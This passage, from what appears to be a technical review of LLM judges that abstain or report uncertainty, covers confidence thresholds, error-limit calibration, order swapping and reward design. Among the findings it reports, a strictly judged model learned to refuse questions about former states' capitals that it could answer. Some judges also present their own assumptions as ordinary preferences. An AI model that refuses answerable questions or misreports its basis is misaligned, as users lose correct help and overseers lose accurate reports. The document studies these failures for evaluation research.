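| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10% | 97% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 23% | 10% | 100% | 100% |

With the option, all four models recognized every unanswerable question, but only Gemini was accurate on the answerable ones. The option also made Claude miss two thirds of the answerable questions. Designers who add a "cannot decide" option should therefore test it on both kinds of question.

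In another experiment, models judged whether an item was among a person's top choices when a tie in the ranking left the answer undetermined. With "uncertain" available, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and Gemini never did. When the researchers asked for a list of top choices first and allowed only "yes" or "no", all four models answered "yes" at least 90% of the time. Because these forced answers strongly favored "yes", collecting more of them would not remove the bias.

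The models did worst when each option was better in a different way. For example, knowing how a person ranks single items doesn't determine whether they would prefer a bundle of their first and tenth items or a bundle of their second and third. In tests with incomplete or tied rankings, where the prompt allowed "can't decide", the models gave that answer at most 20% of the time. They usually chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, without stating that this was an assumption. An LLM judge comparing a safer answer with a richer one might likewise apply its own rule and report the result as an ordinary preference.

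### Do models act on their stated confidence?

A designer could instead ask for a confidence score and tell the model to abstain when the score is too low. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models would follow such a rule when answering questions. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The penalty was given in the prompt. As the penalty increases over this range, the confidence needed to justify answering rises from 9% to 99%.

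The models kept answering almost every question, however large the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, so they often answered when it was too low to justify the risk. Telling them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

The researchers themselves also applied the break-even rule to the models' stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, this improved all ten models' scores at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

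Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their uncertainty but don't act on it. The results support this, but the confidence scores were also seriously flawed. No model scored above zero, the score for abstaining on every question. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence, for example, averaged 89% and differed from its accuracy by about 50 percentage points on average.

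This strengthens the case for recording a judge's verdict with a confidence score and letting software apply the threshold. Calibration also depends on how the score is obtained. In the GPT-5 comparison experiment, asking the model for the probability that A was better gave an average calibration error of 0.12, compared with 0.27 for the probabilities it assigned to the words of its verdict.

### Asking the same judge again

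Repeating a comparison can reveal uncertainty that a judge doesn't report. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare pairs of answers to 29 questions 50 times each, with the option to call a tie. Both answers to each question were good, so many comparisons were close.

On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts differed from its most common verdict on the same question, and a single run would not show this variation. The rate was no more than about 5% for half the questions but above 20% for eight of the 29. On one question it reached 56%, so the most common of the three possible verdicts appeared in only 44% of runs.

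Part of the variation may come from the order of the answers, which Yagubyan randomized between runs. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness in a model's output, reduced the rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. This makes a judge more consistent but not more certain, because a judge that gives two answers nearly equal probability will still pick the same one each time.

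Taking the majority verdict of several runs helps, but the number of runs needed varies greatly between questions. On average, 11 runs were enough for a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs. For the less stable questions, even 50 runs were not enough, and the split between the verdicts is more informative than the majority verdict.

Yagubyan also argues that direct comparison leads judges to report differences that don't exist, because the judges chose winners even though their separate scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10 on average. This evidence is weak because each average came from 50 scores, and with the reported spread, chance alone would produce a gap of only about 0.1 between answers that deserved equal scores. The judges may therefore have detected small but real differences, as GPT-5 often did in the experiment with coarse scores.

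### Swapping the order

Researchers can also ask the judge twice, with the answers in opposite order, and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This finds some undecided cases without relying on the judge to report them. Suppose a judge has no preference for either position and picks the better answer 70% of the time, independently on each run. The two runs will agree on 58% of pairs, and 84% of those verdicts will be right.

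However, the check catches only some guesses. Swapping the answers exposes every guess by a judge that always picks the first one when unsure, but a judge that guesses at random each time will still give matching verdicts on half of the pairs.

Swapping the order of two answers also fails to detect a judge's bias toward some feature of the answers. When GPT-5.5 judged equivalent answers in TraceJudgeBench, its verdicts were mostly wrong, yet its rate of choosing the cited answer differed by only 2.7 percentage points between the two orders.

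Even a judge's ties can depend on the order of the answers. If Zhao and colleagues counted a moderate pair as tied when either order produced a tie, their figures imply that Claude tied on 27 of its 42 pairs in one order only. When Claude and DeepSeek compared two identical answers without citations, they called a tie every time. Judges apparently use the tie option reliably when the answers are identical but erratically when they differ.

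If a judge's verdict changes when the two answers are swapped, calling the result a "tie" is also inaccurate, because an unstable verdict doesn't show that the answers are equally good. "Undecided" is more accurate, and a designer can then send the pair to a better judge.

### "No preference" in a tournament

Abstaining does less harm when other judges can decide the case. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) use panels of LLM judges to choose among eight solutions to a problem. In each match of a knockout tournament, five judges compare two solutions, each on a different aspect, such as logical soundness or the use of units. A judge may answer "no preference", which counts for neither side. The solution with more votes advances, and a coin flip settles a draw.

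In one match, a solution to a counting problem left out some of the possible arrangements. Four judges preferred the correct solution, while the judge that checked units found no meaningful difference. Its abstention made sense because the problem didn't involve units.

To see when the option to abstain helps, suppose two judges on a panel of five can assess the relevant aspect and are each right 80% of the time. The other three can abstain, guess, or follow a weak leaning.

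| What the other three judges do | Chance that the better solution wins |
|---|---|
| Guess at random | 72.5% |
| Answer "no preference" | 80% |
| Follow leanings that are right 60% of the time | 81.5% |

If the judges' errors are independent, abstaining is much better than guessing and slightly worse than reporting a leaning that is weak but informative.

In the tournament, Guan and Du ask each judge twice, swapping the order of the solutions the second time. If the two verdicts conflict, they pick one at random. For a judge that always names a winner, this has the same expected accuracy as asking once in a random order. The second call would be more useful if a conflict counted as "no preference", because the judges whose verdicts stayed the same would then decide the match.

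The full method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. It chose a correct GPT-5.2 solution for 39.8% of the problems from a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 31.2% when the panel made five general comparisons instead of five specialized ones. This supports dividing the comparison into aspects, but it doesn't show how much the "no preference" option contributed. Measuring that would require running the same panel with and without the option.

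## Can an LLM judge's abstentions be tuned to keep errors below a limit?

A designer can usually keep an LLM judge's error rate near or below a chosen limit by withholding verdicts that fall below a confidence threshold, as long as new cases resemble those used to set the threshold. The limit applies only to the verdicts that aren't withheld, and a strict limit can leave most cases undecided.

The usual recipe has four steps:

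1. Get a verdict and an uncertainty score from the judge for every case.
2. Collect human labels for a sample of cases, called the calibration set, and mark where the judge was wrong.
3. Find the loosest threshold at which the error rate among accepted verdicts stays below the limit, with a margin for luck.
4. On new cases, accept verdicts whose uncertainty is below the threshold, and escalate the rest to a stronger model, a search or a person.

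Unlike Chow's rule, this recipe doesn't need calibrated confidence.

### A threshold worked out by hand

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, apply the recipe to judges that compare two answers. They ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and average the two probabilities it gives to answer A. If these are 0.90 and 0.80, the average is 0.85. A judge that strongly favors whichever answer comes first might give 0.95 and 0.15, which average 0.55. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the average p:

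−[p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)]

It is 0.42 for the consistent judge and 0.69, almost the maximum, for the biased one. Averaging therefore makes a bias toward one position show up as high measured uncertainty.

To set the threshold for an error limit α, SCOPE keeps a running total over the accepted calibration cases. Each correct verdict subtracts α, each error adds 1 − α, and the total must be −1 or lower. With n accepted cases and e errors, this means

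n ≥ (e + 1) / α

At a 10% limit, the number of accepted cases must be at least 10 × (errors + 1), so five errors require at least 60 accepted cases. With 60, the 55 correct verdicts subtract 5.5 and the five errors add 4.5, for a total of exactly −1. The observed error rate is 8.3%, slightly below the limit. SCOPE uses the loosest threshold that satisfies the rule and abstains on everything if none does.

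SCOPE is designed to keep the error rate below the limit on average across calibration sets, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too loose. A stricter approach is to require 95% confidence that the chosen threshold meets the limit. The next table compares the two for a single threshold and a 10% limit.

| Errors among accepted calibration cases | Accepted cases needed by SCOPE | Accepted cases needed for 95% confidence |
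|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 29 |
| 1 | 20 | 46 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 |
| 5 | 60 | 103 |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. If the true error rate were 10%, a judge would make five or fewer errors in 103 verdicts only 4.8% of the time.

Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets. They used half the pairs for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The table shows the results for their smallest and largest judges at a 10% error limit.

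| Data | Judge | Error rate when judging everything | Coverage with SCOPE | Error rate among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Qwen (7B) | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| MT-Bench | Llama (70B) | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | Qwen (7B) | 24.3% | 59.4% | 9.9% |
| RewardBench | Llama (70B) | 13.4% | 93.5% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Qwen (7B) | 24.9% | 43.0% | 9.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Llama (70B) | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |

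Tightening the limit to 5% cut Llama's coverage on MT-Bench from 54.3% to 7.2%. When the researchers took the judges' probabilities at face value and accepted every MT-Bench verdict that a judge rated at least 90% likely to be right, 18% to 25% of the accepted verdicts were wrong.

SCOPE also accepted up to 2.4 times as many verdicts as a simpler rule that had no safety margin and used the judge's probability from only one order. A safety margin can only lower coverage, so the gain must come from asking in both orders.

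Llama's overall accuracy on MT-Bench implies that about 61% of the verdicts it withheld were correct, so withheld verdicts are worth storing.

### Cheap judges first

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses abstention to save money as well as to limit errors. A cheap model judges each case first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger model takes over, and the case remains undecided only if the strongest model's confidence is also too low. The paper's main cascade runs from Mistral-7B through GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

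A method called "simulated annotators" measures the judge's confidence. The judge sees the same pair of answers five times, each time after five example preferences from a different person. Its confidence is the average probability it gives the answer it favors, so it falls when the simulated annotators disagree. On AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, this reduced GPT-4's average calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095. However, examples with randomly assigned preferences reduced it to 0.113, so most of the gain didn't depend on imitating real people's tastes.

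Jung and colleagues set the threshold by starting with the strictest one and loosening it step by step. At each step they use the calibration cases to calculate the highest plausible rate of disagreement with people, and they stop before it exceeds the limit. The guarantee is that at least 90% of calibration sets will lead to thresholds that keep disagreement within the limit.

On a subset of Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade exceeded the target while judging 79.1% of cases, and the two cheaper models gave 88.1% of its verdicts. A version with one simulated annotator per judge reached 80.2% agreement on the 77.6% of cases it judged, at about a fifth of GPT-4's cost. At this target, abstaining raised agreement by only about two points, and the lower cost was the larger benefit.

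Whether the cascade saves money depends on the number of simulated annotators. With a target of 85% and five simulated annotators, coverage was 63.2% and the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per case. With one simulated annotator, coverage fell only slightly, to 60.9%, and the cascade cost about two thirds as much as GPT-4.

The safety margin mattered more than the extra annotators. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90%, the researchers also tried setting GPT-4's threshold from the observed agreement rate, without a margin. This covered 57.7% of cases but met the target in only 47.5% of 1,000 random splits. The cascade with a margin covered 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of splits.

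### Search before abstaining

A web search can resolve some of a judge's doubts. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge model decides from memory whether another model answered a factual question correctly. If the judge's uncertainty is below one threshold, the system accepts the verdict. Otherwise, the system searches the web, adds the top three results to the prompt and asks the judge again. It accepts the new verdict if the uncertainty is below a second threshold, and abstains if not. For example, one judge was confident from memory that Steve Carell had voiced a character in *SpongeBob SquarePants*, but changed its verdict when the search results named Johnny Depp.

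The researchers choose the two thresholds together, using 1,000 labeled questions. The next table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen judge with a 20% error limit. In the "empty prompt" test, the judge got the second prompt with no search results.

| Questions | Coverage, memory only | Coverage, empty prompt | Coverage, with search | Accuracy if the judge always searches and never abstains |
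|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 59% | 83% | 100% | 84% |
| PopQA | 3% | Not reported | 100% | 88% |
| Natural Questions | 7% | Not reported | 82% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 5% | 57% | 74% | 76% |

On TriviaQA and PopQA, the judge with search was accurate enough to meet the limit while answering every question, so its full coverage came from better verdicts and not from abstention. On HotpotQA, the empty prompt alone raised coverage from 5% to 57%, so much of the gain came from the second prompt's wording and not from the evidence. The paper attributes the gain to the evidence and states that the tests without search reached at most 7%, but its own table contradicts this.

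A 20% error limit is also lenient. With a 10% limit, the same judge covered 87% of PopQA and 63% of TriviaQA, but only 4% of HotpotQA and 2% of Natural Questions. Search sometimes made the judge less certain, on 14% to 29% of questions depending on the dataset.

An "error" in these systems is a disagreement with the labels, which here came from another language model that compared each answer with a reference. When the researchers instead counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, a larger Qwen judge's coverage of Natural Questions at a 15% error limit fell from 56% to zero, because many good answers now counted as wrong.

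### When new cases differ

The guarantees assume that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another. Their cascade still met its target more than 90% of the time. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches about three months later, most of the top results had changed, but error rates stayed below the limit.

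Larger changes could do more damage. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each known type of input and uses a cautious one for unfamiliar inputs. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift and recalibrating when the drift passes a preset level. Fresh labels are still needed with either precaution, because a judge that becomes less accurate may remain just as confident.

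Even without any drift, a limit on the average error rate allows large differences between kinds of case. If half the accepted verdicts concern chat and half concern code, error rates of 2% and 18% satisfy a 10% limit. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) shows how differently one threshold can behave. The judge, Jev, accepted only verdicts with confidence of at least 0.95:

| Task | Share of cases accepted | Accuracy on accepted cases |
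|---|---|---|
| Checking whether an answer is correct | 28.0% | 99.2% |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 38.2% | 86.7% |
| Rating one answer | 1.7% | 69.3% |

Setting a threshold for each kind of case solves this, but each kind then needs its own calibration labels.

### The luck of the search

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of cases and its uncertainty scores are useless, so no threshold can lower its error rate. The judge will be correct on all ten calibration cases with the lowest uncertainty scores about 11% of the time (0.8 to the power of 10). When that happens, SCOPE's rule with a 10% error limit accepts some verdicts, and 20% of those it accepts on new cases will be wrong.

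This example contradicts SCOPE's theorem, which states that the average error rate stays below the limit for any judge. The proof treats a new case as interchangeable with the calibration cases even after those cases have set the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) warns that a standard method of this kind can fail badly when the quantity it controls can both rise and fall as the threshold changes, as SCOPE's running total can.

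SCOPE's test results suggest that the problem is probably small with informative scores and 1,000 calibration cases. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, for an average loss over all cases, the extra risk from searching over thresholds grows only with the logarithm of the number of thresholds and shrinks as the calibration set grows. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that an error rate among accepted cases is harder to control because the number of accepted cases also varies.

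Jung and colleagues avoid most of the problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure, so a lucky result at a looser threshold can't count once a stricter one has failed.

The web-search system must correct for a larger search, because 1,000 calibration cases allow up to a million pairs of thresholds. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of pairs. With a million pairs and a 10% error limit, even a judge that made no errors would need 160 accepted calibration cases instead of 29. At that limit, the correction cut coverage from 63% to 1% on TriviaQA and from 87% to zero on PopQA. At a 20% limit, it left coverage unchanged on PopQA but cut it from 82% to 5% on Natural Questions.

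Badshah and colleagues reasonably call this correction too severe, since neighboring thresholds accept almost the same cases. They use the uncorrected thresholds for their main results and report that average error rates stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and dataset. But the guarantee concerns individual calibration sets, and an average doesn't show how many of them led to error rates above the limit.

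### The missing ties

SCOPE followed Jung and colleagues in excluding from its tests every pair that people had called a tie. The judge had to name a winner or abstain, but because ties were excluded, the tests did not measure whether it abstained when neither answer was better.

Omitting ties could push the error rate well above the limit. Suppose a judge is given 1,000 new pairs, of which 200 are ties. It reaches verdicts on 55% of the 800 decisive pairs and gets 10% of those verdicts wrong, which makes 44 errors in 440 verdicts. If it also names a winner in 30% of the ties, it adds 60 verdicts, all wrong. Its error rate is then 104 out of 500, or 21%, about twice the limit. To avoid this, a designer can keep ties in the calibration set and count any winner named in a tie as an error.

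Jung and colleagues tested one dataset with a tie label, Auto-J. When GPT-4 judged every case, it agreed with people on only 63.2% of them, but the cascade could still guarantee up to 80% agreement by abstaining more.

### Who reviews the withheld cases?

Flowcharts of these systems often show abstained cases going to human review, but the experiments usually omit that step. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* says in a footnote that its researchers excluded these cases instead of having people review them. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* also doesn't specify the review process. The reported error limits therefore apply only to the cases the judge decides, not to a whole dataset. For the Llama judge on MT-Bench, reviewers would need an error rate of about 10% on the 46% of pairs it leaves undecided to keep the overall error rate at 10%.

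Those pairs are also harder for people. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgments per case. On average, 90% of the judgments matched the majority on cases their system judged, compared with 82% on cases where it abstained. Random choices would give 69% to 75%, so people still agreed more often than chance when the system abstained, but a single reviewer's verdict would be less reliable on those cases.

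Even so, partial automation can save a lot of work. *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies a 10% error limit to a judge of AI agents' work, using records that take a reviewer about six minutes each. For every 1,000 records, or 100 hours of review, the judge saved about 59 hours on one set of web tasks and 30 on a set of tool-use tasks. On one set of coding tasks, its scores barely distinguished good work from bad and no threshold met the limit, so every record rightly went to reviewers and the judge saved no time.

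Some systems escalate uncertain cases to a stronger model instead. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) passes Jev's uncertain cases to GPT-6 and tests a rule that requires 95% confidence that the combined accuracy is no more than two points below GPT-6's. This limits how much accuracy the designer loses by using the cheaper judge, but it doesn't limit the errors that both models make. The paper also counts errors made with at least 90% confidence, which a threshold is unlikely to send to the stronger model.

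### Ignorance or disagreement?

Expert labels help most where the judge lacks knowledge and least where experts disagree. SCOPE's entropy score can't distinguish these cases, because either can produce a probability near 0.5.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to separate the components of a judge's uncertainty. The judge predicts how a group of experts would divide their labels. A statistical model then treats this prediction as equivalent to some number of real labels, based on the judge's accuracy on similar items, and adds any labels experts have already given.

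Suppose the judge predicts an even split on two items, and its prediction counts as much as five expert labels. One item has no expert labels yet, and the other has ten, divided five to five. Both estimates are 50%, so their entropy is the same. But one more label would move the estimate to 58% for the unlabeled item and only 53% for the other, so the expert's time is better spent on the unlabeled item.

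Lail tested this on 3,113 sentence pairs, each labeled by 100 annotators for whether one sentence follows from the other. Each item started with zero to ten visible labels, and Lail used each method to choose a tenth of the items for more labeling. Choosing by estimated ignorance removed 83% more error than choosing by entropy (15.0 units against 8.2), but choosing the items with the fewest visible labels removed about as much (14.3).

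The simple rule did so well because the judge was about equally reliable on all items, which made the estimate of ignorance depend mostly on the number of labels. The experiment shows that ranking by entropy wastes expert time, but it doesn't show that a designer needs the more complex model. Such a model could help more where the judge is much more reliable on some subjects than on others.

The judge's stated confidence would have been a poor substitute. In a separate test, Lail described weighted dice to the judge and had it predict their rolls. Its confidence averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information, and 15 when the description was informative enough for the judge to predict almost perfectly.

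### What training does with a withheld verdict

When a judge's verdicts serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, the developer must decide what reward to give an answer on which the judge abstains. Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely. The developer can therefore give an undecided answer the average reward, which leaves it out of the update, or a lower reward, which makes it less likely.

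In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) leave out answers on which two LLM judges strongly disagree. If three undisputed answers have rewards of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, a disputed fourth gets their average, 0.4, so training neither encourages nor discourages it.

In one experiment, researchers trained a small model on medical questions. Averaging the two judges' scores produced a result of 0.307 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most raised this to 0.347, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge. The gain over plain averaging is large for so few answers, but the lead over the best single judge is small, and another language model graded the benchmark.

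The effect of scoring undecided answers zero depends on how many there are. If every answer in a group gets zero, each score equals the group average and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) face this problem in mathematics in *JURY-RL*, where they use software to try to prove that the most common answer in each group is correct. If the proof succeeds, they reward the answers that match the most common one. If it fails, rewarding those answers anyway could reinforce a popular mistake.

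The method penalizes the majority answer when it is unproven and divides rewards among the others, favoring those that several attempts agree on. Suppose five of eight attempts answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. With the penalty parameter set to 1, each 12 gets −0.23, each 15 gets 0.49 and the 9 gets 0.18. This keeps training going, and the paper reports better results than other methods that use no answer labels. But the method treats "can't tell" as evidence against the majority answer, and the proof software can also fail when the answer is right, as the paper acknowledges. If 12 was correct, the model has learned to prefer wrong answers.

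*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) provides the clearest evidence of the harm this can do. Yue and Vance trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earned 1 if the judge accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" earned 0.5. Lenient judges accepted so many wrong answers that the models never learned to abstain, so they made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers.

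At that setting, one judge accepted only answers it rated more than 98% likely to be correct. It rated "Rome" 96% likely to be the capital of the Roman Republic, so the answer earned nothing, and the model would have done better to say "I don't know". Among the 750 training questions, a Llama model correctly answered 12 about capitals of former states, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. After training, the model refused to name the capital for 98% of the former states whose capitals it had known, including the Roman Empire, although none of those questions had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals.

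Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers. With a threshold that accepted as many answers as the true answer key did, the model refused 5% of the former capitals when all 12 verdicts were favorable and 90% when none were. The model could still name most of the capitals it refused. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the right one in 94% of those cases.

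The judge's overall strictness explains part of the loss. When the researchers randomly rejected correct answers until the model abstained equally often overall, it abstained on 50% of the former capitals. The rest of the loss came from the judge's tendency to reject answers about former states in particular. Judges from several companies shared this tendency, so a majority vote of five judges still removed 85% of the category for one model and 95% for the other. Overall accuracy and abstention rates didn't reveal the loss.

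The harm came from giving a probably correct answer the same reward as a wrong one. Leaving such answers out of the update, or using the judge's probability as the reward, would avoid that mistake. With the second method, "Rome" would earn 0.96, well above the 0.5 for abstaining. Yue and Vance tested neither method, and the second could bring back the problems of a lenient judge.

They did find an alternative that needs no judge. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained model and treated the most common one as correct if at least 20 samples agreed. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. On new questions, models trained this way scored on average within 0.2 points (out of 100) of models trained with the true answer key, and they refused to answer only about 10% of the questions about former capitals. The threshold of 20 was too low for one overconfident model, so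 a developer still needs some labeled questions to check the threshold.

The experiments covered only short factual questions and small models. In one attempt with a different task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories. Yue and Vance recommend that developers who use a strict judge count its rejections of probably correct answers by question type before training, then count the model's refusals by type afterward.

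## How does the choice change validation results and rankings?

A limit on an LLM judge's error rate means little if the human labels that define an error come from forced choices. When a case allows two reasonable labels and people must pick one, a judge that picks the other is counted as wrong. The results of leaderboards and accuracy studies also depend on how the analyst counts undecided cases.

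### What raters accept and what they pick

The fullest account of the first problem comes from Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. One equation links raters' response sets, meaning all the ratings they consider reasonable, to the ratings they pick under forced choice:

O = Fθ

Here θ is the share of raters with each response set, and O is the share who pick each option when they have to choose. F is a table of the probabilities that a rater with a given response set picks each option. A rater who accepts only "toxic" always picks "toxic", so on a question with two options, only the entries for raters who accept both are uncertain.

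Suppose 30% of people think a comment can only be called "toxic", 30% think it can only be called "not toxic", and 40% accept both. Let f be the probability that someone who accepts both picks "toxic". The share of forced ratings that are "toxic" is then

0.3 + 0.4f

If people give the writer the benefit of the doubt whenever they accept both labels, f is 0 and 30% of their forced ratings are "toxic". Suppose an LLM judge produces the same mix of response sets over repeated runs, but picks "toxic" whenever it accepts both labels. Its f is 1, so 70% of its forced ratings are "toxic". The table also includes a second judge that never accepts both labels.

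| | People | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only "toxic" | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accept only "not toxic" | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| Accept both | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Pick "toxic" when forced | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Consider "toxic" reasonable | 70% | 70% | 30% |

Judge 2 does better on forced ratings because it matches people's percentages exactly, while judge 1 gets the majority label wrong. But a moderator might want to remove any comment that at least half of raters could reasonably call toxic. Under that rule, the moderator would remove this comment based on people's response sets or judge 1's, but not based on judge 2's.

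Collecting more forced ratings doesn't help. A result of 30% "toxic" fits all of these populations:

| Accept only "toxic" | Accept only "not toxic" | Accept both | f | Consider "toxic" reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 0% | Any value | 30% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.5 | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | 0 | 70% |
| 30% | 0% | 70% | 0 | 100% |

The last two rows have the same f, so knowing how raters choose when unsure is not enough. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced ratings determine the response sets only when a task is "fully specified", with a separate option for every response set that raters may hold. A question with n options has up to 2ⁿ − 1 response sets, which is 3 for two options, 7 for three and 31 for five. When there are more response sets than options, the equation has more unknowns than the forced ratings can determine. *BayesJudge*'s proof about hidden ties, described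 earlier, relies on a similar excess of unknowns.

Adding a clearly defined "maybe" option fully specifies a yes/no question, but a simpler instruction may be enough if the designer already knows how the ratings will be used. Telling raters to answer "toxic" whenever that is a reasonable reading sets f to 1, so the share of "toxic" ratings becomes the 70% that the moderator needs. These ratings don't show how many of those raters also accept "not toxic", but the moderator doesn't need that number.

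### Picking the wrong judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks, such as judging whether a comment is toxic, whether a summary is accurate, and whether one sentence follows from another. Nine commercial language models rated the same items in both formats. The researchers then used different measures of agreement with people to choose the best judge, and checked how well each chosen judge performed in two practical uses, deciding which outputs to filter and estimating what share of outputs had a given property.

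Guerdan and colleagues report that judges chosen with forced ratings performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an example from the paper's code repository, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

The 31% is a worst case. In an earlier version of the study, with eight judges, the effect of using forced-choice measures to select a judge varied by task. On one of the sentence tasks, the judge that scored best on a forced-choice measure was also best at the practical job. On summary fluency, the judge selected this way misestimated the share of fluent summaries by 28 percentage points more than the best judge did.

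Forced choice distorts validation results when raters resolve doubt differently. For each judge, the researchers estimated β, the probability that it would include the positive option in its response set after picking the negative one under forced choice. For fluency, β ranged from 0.10 to 0.53 across judges in the earlier version. In simulations, forced-choice measures worked about as well as the others when people and judges leaned the same way in doubtful cases. When people and judges leaned in opposite directions, selecting judges by the measures based on majority labels gave poor results.

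The study's main weakness is that no people supplied response sets. The existing datasets contained only forced ratings, so the researchers constructed human response sets by assuming a value of β. If 30% of people chose "toxic" and β is 0.3, then 30% of the other 70% also accept "toxic", so 51% in total consider it reasonable. The researchers tried values across the range they had measured in the judges, but nobody knows where people fall in that range. In the earlier version, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. They also assumed that people who chose the positive option accepted nothing else, and that β is the same for every item in a task.

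The comparison also favors response sets by design, because both practical jobs use people's response sets to define the right decision. Guerdan and colleagues defend this by arguing that whoever uses the judge should decide how to resolve doubtful cases. A children's site might remove a comment if 20% of raters could reasonably call it toxic, and a political forum only if 80% could. The argument is good for filtering but weaker for a developer who wants to predict which label people will pick, since forced ratings measure that directly.

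They make four recommendations:

- Fully specify the task where possible, with a clearly defined "maybe" or "tie" option.
- Otherwise, collect response sets, and compare the share of people who accept each option with the share of the judge's runs that accept it.
- If forced ratings already exist, collect both kinds of rating on a small sample and use it to estimate how people settle doubt.
- If only forced ratings are available, compare the full distribution of ratings instead of majority labels.

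The first recommendation needs careful wording when raters compare two answers. A tie option fully specifies the task only if raters must also choose it when either verdict would be reasonable. A "tie" could then mean either that the answers are about equally good or that a rater could reasonably prefer either one. A separate "either verdict is reasonable" option would distinguish these cases.

The third recommendation seems the most useful for the effort it takes. According to the repository, about 100 paired ratings should be enough. In the toxicity example, about 70 of 100 people would pick "not toxic" and 40 of those would accept both labels, which gives a β of 0.57 with a margin of error of about 0.12. If the share of people who pick each label under forced choice is already well known, the estimated share who consider "toxic" reasonable is then 70%, give or take 8 points. That is precise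 enough to tell whether the share is above a threshold of 50%, but not whether it is above or below 75%.

The fourth is a fallback, and the advice on how to follow it has changed. The earlier version recommended one form of Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions, while the repository recommends a related measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence. Neither measure can recover information that the forced ratings didn't capture.

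Response sets may take longer to collect when a question has many options, but they could save time on a yes/no question that a rater would otherwise agonize over. Fully specifying the task can also reduce the number of ratings needed. In the simulations, judges chosen with one rating per item on a fully specified task were as good as those chosen with three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

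### What a draw does to a leaderboard

On a site such as Chatbot Arena, users don't have to pick a winner, so whoever ranks the models has to decide what a draw means. Many rankings use methods from chess, such as the Elo system. In Elo, model A's expected score against model B is the Bradley-Terry probability, on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

After each comparison, A's rating changes by K(y − E), where K sets the size of the updates, y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and E is A's expected score. If A is 100 points ahead, E is 0.64. With K set to 10, A gains 3.6 points for a win, loses 6.4 for a loss and loses 1.4 for a draw, while B's rating changes by the opposite amount. A draw therefore moves the two ratings closer together, as though it were evidence that the models are equally good.

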